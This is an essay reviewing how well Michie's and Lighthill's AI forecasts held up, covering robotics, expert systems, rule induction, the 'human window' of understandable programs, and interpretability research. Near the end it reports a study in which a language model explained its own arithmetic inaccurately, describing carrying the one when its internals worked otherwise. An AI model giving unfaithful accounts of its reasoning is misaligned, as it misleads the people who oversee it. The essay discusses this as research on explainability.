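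Lighthill's predictions about particular tasks were less accurate. He wrote that machine recognition of handwriting appeared "completely out of reach", but by the late 1990s banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques. His forecast that the field would split is too vague to score, because he never explained how to tell a split from ordinary specialisation. Vision, speech and robotics acquired their own conferences, but universities went on teaching artificial intelligence as one subject. In a 1986 interview, he nevertheless said that the field had developed "very much as I forecast". His prediction about funding deserves little credit, because his own report helped to make it come true.

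### How useful robots arrived

Factories began regularly using robots with cameras in the 1980s. Most succeeded because engineers controlled the lighting and the position of the parts, so the robot had little to work out. This was close to what Lighthill had recommended. Assembling toys with Freddy had also shown that programming assembly as a list of hand positions was laborious, but the University of Edinburgh notes that commercial assembly robots went on using that method.

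The first rover to drive on Mars, NASA's Sojourner, landed in 1997. It could avoid some obstacles, but people on Earth chose where it went. Perseverance, which landed in 2021, does much of its driving without help and can choose some rocks to examine, though scientists still decide the aims of its mission. NASA did not need Michie's complete system to explore Mars, because it could leave most of the thinking to people. No rover explores and assembles its own instruments in the way he described. Michie gave ten years as a minimum, so that claim was correct but cautious.

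Household robots developed in a way that Michie's seven requirements would have ruled out. The Roomba vacuum cleaner went on sale in 2002, and the early models had no map of the room. They moved about, turned when they bumped into something and eventually covered most of the floor. Some of Michie's contemporaries had seen the appeal of working without a map. In 1968 Edward Feigenbaum, one of the creators of DENDRAL, reported a view from the Stanford Research Institute that the world itself is the most efficient store of information about it.

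More general robots began to improve quickly in the 2020s, when researchers trained neural networks on pictures, text and recordings of robots at work. In 2025, the American company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. The same year, the company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 humanoid household robot, with remote human operators to help with chores it had not learned. General-purpose robots are therefore no longer a mirage, but they are still much less reliable than people. Some machines can climb stairs, open doors or travel along a street, but an ordinary commercial robot still cannot make the whole trip to the tobacconist in any weather, in an unfamiliar town.

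| Forecast | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1973: complete primitive models are "not very far off" | The date depends on how primitive a model may be | Too vague to score |
| Michie, 1973: a fully autonomous Mars rover needs ten years of research first | None existed by 1983, or by 2026 | Right |
| Lighthill, 1972: no general system that learns from a large body of knowledge before 2000 | None appeared in time | Right |
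| Lighthill, 1972: artificial intelligence will split apart as a field | It specialised but survived | Too vague to score |
| Lighthill, 1973: the general-purpose robot is a mirage | Early versions exist, with human help | Still open |

### The seven requirements in 2026

Michie's list remains a good test, and a system does not need a body to pass it, since Michie first proposed building the integrated cognitive system in software. The best current candidate is a coding agent, an AI program that takes a request in ordinary language, then reads files, writes code and runs it until the job is done.

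| Requirement | Freddy II, about 1973 | Coding agent, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal representation | Yes, but mostly flat views of parts | Yes, from the files it reads |
| Planning | Almost none | Yes |
| Checking and choosing a branch | Yes | Yes, by running tests and reading the results |
| Recovery from failure | When sorting parts, but not when assembling them | Usually |
| Complex, ill-structured surroundings | Only a heap of known parts | Yes, within software |
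| New goals and its own methods | No, people programmed each assembly | Yes |
| Learning from its own record | No, it learned only how parts looked | Partly |

Freddy hardly qualified as artificial intelligence under Michie's rule that a program must meet most of the seven requirements. The coding agent clearly meets six. It can keep notes on what worked and consult them later, but its neural network usually stays the same from one job to the next. Most of its induction happened earlier, when its makers trained it. Michie picked out the missing part in 1973 as the least understood.

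Michie's forecast that a complete working model was near is too vague to score, because different standards for such a model give dates decades apart. An improved version of the Stanford robot might have met a lower standard in the 1970s. Someone who accepts written notes as learning would say that a complete working model now exists, about fifty years after his forecast.

### Does the lost funding excuse him?

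Michie could reasonably say that he never had a chance to finish his work on Freddy, and his forecast presumably assumed that funding would continue. But he had drafted a detailed reply to Lighthill in August 1972, so he already knew what Lighthill had written when he published the forecast.

The stronger objection is that nobody else managed it soon either. Michie estimated that the American effort was at least twenty times the size of the British one. American funders also cut back on robots in the 1970s, so the comparison is imperfect, but laboratories in several countries kept working on the problem for decades. In the mid-1980s, researchers at Edinburgh tried to make RAPT reason about small errors in the sizes and positions of parts. According to the University of Edinburgh, the attempt "foundered on a combinatorial explosion of computation", the obstacle that Lighthill had stressed.

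The systems that came closest to Michie's list needed neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers and enormous collections of text and pictures to train them on, which no grant could have bought in 1973. More money would probably have given Edinburgh a better Freddy, and perhaps kept Britain nearer the front of the field, but it would not have produced a complete integrated cognitive system within a few years. The loss of funding does not explain why Michie thought such a system was close.

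## Systems in use: learned rules and machines that people can understand

### Why specialists could not state their rules

After losing the Freddy project, Michie turned to expert systems, programs that give specialist advice by applying stored rules taken from human expertise. Each rule pairs a situation with an action. The program compares its rules with the facts it has about the case, picks a rule that fits, acts on it and repeats the process. If a user asks why, it can display the rules it used. In *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, Michie (1985) would not call a program an expert system if it gave good advice but could not justify it to an expert, though he accepted that it might be valuable software.

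American developers usually built these systems by having a "knowledge engineer" interview a specialist and turn the answers into rules. Michie told a conference in Canterbury in April 1984 that this craft was nearly ten years old, yet he could count the systems earning money "on the fingers of two hands". Feigenbaum, of the DENDRAL project, had already called the interview the field's bottleneck. Forsyth (1984), in *Machine Learning Systems*, independently described getting knowledge out of experts as "arduous and labour-intensive".

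Michie's laboratory tested how the bottleneck varied between skills and concluded that the more complex a skill was, the less of it an expert could put into words. Developers therefore could not solve the problem simply by spending longer on the interviews. Michie (1990), in *Lighthill 17 years on*, explained the result with a standard finding from psychology, that people can lose the ability to describe a skill as it becomes automatic. A skilled typist, for example, can type the alphabet in a few seconds but needs several minutes to write the letters on a blank diagram of the keyboard, and often finds a letter only by typing it and seeing where the finger goes. Michie's rule of thumb was that experts who make each decision in less than a second can say nothing useful about how they do it, while those who take more than a minute can explain some of their strategy.

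Experts train apprentices mostly by taking them through well-chosen examples, and Michie proposed training machines the same way. In rule induction, the specialist supplies example decisions and the program works out rules that would produce them.

### How a program finds a rule

ID3, a program by the Australian computer scientist Ross Quinlan, made this practical. Quinlan was visiting Stanford in 1978 when he tried a programming exercise that Michie had set for a class there. He extended a method that the psychologist Earl Hunt had published in the 1960s and computer scientists had overlooked.

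Suppose an expert has decided whether a pilot or an automatic system should land a spacecraft in six invented cases:

| Case | Runway visible? | Craft stable? | Wind | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | Light | Automatic |
| 2 | No | No | Strong | Automatic |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Medium | Automatic |
| 4 | Yes | No | Light | Manual |
| 5 | Yes | No | Medium | Manual |
| 6 | Yes | No | Strong | Manual |

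ID3 looks for the question that best separates the automatic cases from the manual ones. It uses entropy to measure how mixed a group is. If a fraction *p* of the group is automatic, the entropy is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). This is 1 for an even mixture and 0 when every case has the same decision. The six cases start with an entropy of 1 because three are automatic and three are manual.

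Asking about visibility produces one group of two cases, both automatic, with an entropy of 0. The other group has one automatic case and three manual ones, with an entropy of 0.81. Weighted by the size of the groups, the average is 0.54. The program does the same sum for each question:

| Question | Average entropy afterwards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Is the runway visible? | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Is the craft stable? | 0.81 | 0.19 |
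| How strong is the wind? | 1.00 | 0 |

Visibility scores highest, so it becomes the first question. The program then repeats the process on the four cases with a visible runway, where stability separates the decisions perfectly. The finished rule is to land automatically if the runway is out of sight or the craft is stable, and otherwise to land by hand. The rule doesn't use the wind at all. Michie noticed that experts often listed unnecessary measurements like this one, though they had no trouble naming the ones that mattered.

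When the collection of examples is large, ID3 makes a rule from a small sample and looks for cases that the rule gets wrong. It adds these to the sample and makes a new rule from scratch. A hard problem could take about twenty rounds.

### Learned rules at work

Michie's best evidence came from a test on soybean diseases at the University of Illinois in the 1970s. Researchers interviewed Barry Jacobsen, a plant pathologist, and wrote down his rules for telling 19 diseases apart. They also gave a program 307 diagnosed cases, each with 35 measurements, and it learned its own rules from them. When both sets of rules were tested on the same 376 new cases, Jacobsen's were right 83% of the time and the program's made only one mistake. Jacobsen worked on his rules until they reached 93%, then gave up and adopted the program's for his reference work.

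The evidence for the commercial systems is weaker because most of the figures come from Michie. He helped to run Intelligent Terminals Ltd, which sold rule-induction software, including RuleMaster.

| System | Task | Size | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WILLARD | Forecasting severe thunderstorms | 30 linked rules from about 140 examples | Compared well with US government forecasters in "a number of test cases" |
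| EARL | Finding faults in electrical transformers | Not given | Agreed with its expert in all 30 tests |
| Shuttle landing rules | Choosing automatic or manual landing | 15 examples with six features | None given |
| Westinghouse system | Refining uranium fuel | Not given | Over $10 million a year in returns |

EARL's perfect score shows that it had copied its expert, but the test would have counted any mistake they shared as a success. An insurance company did use EARL, and some of the transformers cost as much as $1.5 million to replace.

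According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Shuttle Landing Control* (1988), Michie reported that Roger Burke's group at NASA used RuleMaster to produce understandable rules about when an automatic landing of the Space Shuttle was preferable. *Space Shuttle Autolanding Domain* (1988) lists 15 examples, nine of which favour automatic landing. The six features allow 256 combinations, but one example could cover many of them by leaving a feature unspecified. The full table in R Documentation's *shuttle* treats 253 combinations as known and leaves three as a test. Astronauts always took over the controls before touchdown, so no landing fully tested the automatic option.

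The largest saving was at Westinghouse, the American nuclear company. Michie said in the 2001 interview with Richard Wheeler that the company had "generously acknowledged" the returns. No independent measurement of them is known, but Westinghouse paid for most of the robotics laboratory at Michie's Turing Institute, which suggests it was a satisfied customer. Michie also reported in 1990 that the German firm Siemens had installed a system of more than 30,000 rules, which nobody could feasibly have written from interviews.

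### Forecasts about learning from examples

Michie edited *Expert Systems in the Micro-Electronic Age* in 1979, when the expert systems business was still young. Five years later he published *The Creative Computer* with Rory Johnston and gave the Canterbury talk. By then investors were investing heavily in expert systems. The boom ended in the late 1980s, when sales of the specialised computers that ran many of these systems collapsed.

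In 1984, before the crash, Michie said that either the craft had "reached the end of its useful life" or developers needed a way around the interviews. He believed the second, and by 1990 he reported that every profitable artificial intelligence company he knew used induction. But his own method did not take over the industry. In a 2001 interview he complained that its most developed form was academically unknown, "or at best unused". Expert systems did not disappear, and Wheeler said in the same interview that one kind or another checked most credit transactions.

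The talk contains two undated forecasts. The first was that programs learned from examples, and the method of producing them, would "filter into software practice" once the industry knew about the tools. This happened, as descendants of ID3 became standard for finding patterns in tables of data and neural networks took learning from examples much further. The second was that specialists would more often receive new and better reference works written by machines, as Jacobsen had.

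Inductive logic programming is a form of rule induction that can handle relations between things, such as who is whose grandparent. In 2001 Michie also predicted that its users would "in the end" break large problems into small parts and learn a rule for each.

| Forecast | Deadline | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984: programs learned from examples will enter ordinary software practice | None | They became common | Right |
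| 1984: machine-made reference works for specialists will become more common | None | Some appeared, but he did not say how many to expect | Too vague to score |
| 2001: users of inductive logic programming will begin to learn rules in small parts | None | Researchers were doing so by 2022, on small problems | Right |

Michie was right about the general direction, but he did not foresee that programs would learn for themselves what to measure. In 1984 he knew of no way to decide this except to ask a human specialist. Modern neural networks learn it from pictures, sound or text, which is one reason they spread so far beyond the problems that ID3 could handle.

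### The human window

Quinlan's next experiment with ID3 showed Michie what could go wrong. The program had to recognise chess positions with king and rook against king and knight in which the side with the knight would soon lose. Quinlan chose 49 features and gave the program 715 examples, and it produced a rule in 34 seconds. The rule was as accurate as the best conventional program Quinlan could write, which had taken him months, and it ran five times faster.

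A chess master could make no sense of the rule. Michie called the result "a total blackout". His laboratory had the same problem with other chess endings, as did companies that used induction to find faults in circuit boards.

A complete table of an ending is an even clearer case. ChessBase's *How God plays chess* describes how a computer at Bell Labs made one for king and queen against king and rook. It first marked every position in which Black was already checkmated, then the positions from which White could give mate in one move, then those in which every Black move led to one of these, and so on backwards. In half a day it covered 1.9 million positions and showed that White never needs more than 31 moves to win. The American champion Walter Browne played a winning position against the table and failed to win within 50 moves. The table gives the best moves in every position, but it contains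 no ideas that could have helped him.

Michie used the term "human window" for the range of program designs whose reasoning a person can follow and check. A lookup table falls outside this range because it needs far more memory than a person has, and a program that searches through millions of moves falls outside it because it needs far more calculation than a person can do. Chess masters work between these extremes, using a large but manageable stock of patterns and a little calculation.

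His remedy was to make the program divide its work as a person would. Alen Shapiro, a doctoral student at Edinburgh, had experts break a chess ending into smaller questions with names that were meaningful to them. Shapiro then used induction to find a short rule for each question. WILLARD's 30 linked rules were organized the same way. Michie found that systems like these could sometimes justify decisions more fully than the experts whose skill they had copied, an ability he called "superarticulacy".

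Michie accepted that opaque programs were good enough for some jobs, but he worried about their use in nuclear power stations and in the American system for detecting a missile attack. A two-year study for the European Economic Community had already persuaded him that much control software written by people was too hard to understand, and he feared that cheap, automatically generated programs would make this worse.

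### Three grades of machine learning

In 1988 Michie turned this concern into a standard for judging machines, in a paper called *Machine learning in the next five years*. Despite the title, later researchers remember it for three definitions with no deadline attached. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) summarises them:

- A weak learner gets better at making predictions as it receives more data.
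- A strong learner also states what it has learned in explicit symbols, such as written rules.
- An ultra-strong learner also teaches people what it has learned, so that they do better than they would by studying the data alone.

On this scale MENACE, the matchbox machine, was a weak learner. Quinlan's chess program was strong because it produced an explicit rule, but it was not ultra-strong because the chess master learned nothing from that rule.

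The highest grade is demanding, but researchers can test for it by measuring whether people perform better after reading an explanation, rather than judging whether the explanation looks clear. For a long time, few tried. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-strong machine learning*, point out that the textbook definitions of the 1990s kept only accuracy because it was easy to measure, unlike understanding. They argue that this eventually favoured statistical methods over those that produce readable rules.

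Thirty years after the paper, a group led by Michie's former student Stephen Muggleton ran the first experiment to demonstrate ultra-strong learning. Volunteers could not reliably work out a concept about relations from examples, but they could apply it to new cases when given a definition that a program called Metagol had learned. Another of the group's experiments showed that even a correct rule can easily become hard to follow. Both the complexity of a program and its use of unnamed concepts affected people's understanding. For example, a program that defines "grandparent" may need the concept of a parent, which may appear only under a label such as "p1" if it has no name.

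A machine's explanation can also do harm. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020) tested people on simple two-player games. Compared with people learning alone, those given a suitably simple explanation did better and those given an overly complex one did worse. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) connects this effect with Michie's human window and suggests that explanations do harm when learning a rule means considering more possibilities than working memory can manage. Teaching simpler concepts first, then building on them, reduces that number. These experiments support Michie's main idea, but they used much smaller problems than the ones he worried about.

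### The warnings from Villa Serbelloni

Michie had worried about incomprehensible machines since at least 1972, when he convened a meeting at Villa Serbelloni. In *Nature* the following year, he described the meeting's discussion of computer networks that might one day run a city's electricity, traffic, police and banks, and of the risk that people could come to depend on systems nobody could fully understand or control. The suggested remedies included auditing computer programs, writing programs that could analyse other programs, and using machines to teach people how to use intelligent systems.

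Powell found a longer list of dangers in the meeting's unpublished outline. It included the loss of freedom as machines took over decisions, "aids for political megalomaniacs", a democratic tyranny with better means of detecting, persuading and coercing people, and "international cut-throat competition in machine intelligence".

The participants did little about any of this. They jointly concluded that the field needed more time to develop, and they committed themselves to no further work. Nearly all of them were computer specialists, and the villa's director thought the group badly needed anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers. Michie was more persistent. He asked for £4,000 for a two-year study. He also tried to arrange another meeting in Greece in 1974, 1975 and 1976, this time with a historian and a Labour politician among those invited. He could not find enough money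 or interest.

Much of the list has come true. Countries and companies compete fiercely over artificial intelligence, and governments use it to watch their citizens. But the group gave no dates and mostly described what could happen, so these were warnings more than forecasts. They also came from the group as a whole.

Powell argues that the participants cannot claim technical foresight, because the harms came from neural networks and other methods they had not considered. This is fair for surveillance and persuasion, which rely heavily on systems that learn from huge collections of data, but less convincing for the warning about dependence. Michie wrote in 1973 that the backbone of the city networks would come from "conventional computing technology", and ordinary software has since done this kind of harm. British courts convicted hundreds of people who ran local post offices, largely because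 of false shortfalls reported by an accounting system called Horizon, which the defendants had no practical way to check.

By 1984 Michie also had technical evidence, from Quinlan's rule and the tests that followed, that machine learning could make the problem worse. He had seen a program learn from examples, outperform a skilled programmer and leave an expert with no idea how it worked, though he had not foreseen modern neural networks.

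Auditing has had a slower start. New York City, for example, has required yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. An audit can show that a tool treats groups of people differently, but it need not explain how the tool reaches its decisions, so it provides only part of what Michie wanted.

### Did the opaque systems win?

As of 2026, the most capable systems are neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers that nobody can read as rules. Michie had thought that the areas with the strongest demand, such as complex and dangerous decisions, would need programs people could understand. He overestimated how much customers would insist on an explanation. Buyers have accepted opaque systems for medical images, driving and programming because they work well.

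Michie warned about what happens when people rely on machines they cannot check, and the success of these systems does not refute that warning. Researchers are now trying to work out what trained neural networks do. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. But when asked how it had got the answer, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. Like Michie's typist, it could do the task but could not reliably explain how. The researchers said their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

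Explanations can be fluent without helping people learn. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) used language models to turn learned rules into plain English, then tested whether the explanations helped people learn a strategy. They received high ratings for quality, but people who read them did no better than people who studied alone, so the explanations failed by Michie's standard.

The most encouraging result comes from chess. Schut and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero, a neural network that learned the game by playing itself, for ideas missing from human play. They picked positions that illustrated these ideas and showed four grandmasters the moves AlphaZero would play. All four then did better on new positions of the same kind. This comes close to ultra-strong learning from an opaque system. Michie's definitions did not allow for that, because they required the machine to state its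 knowledge in symbols first. With only four players and no comparison group, the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from practice.
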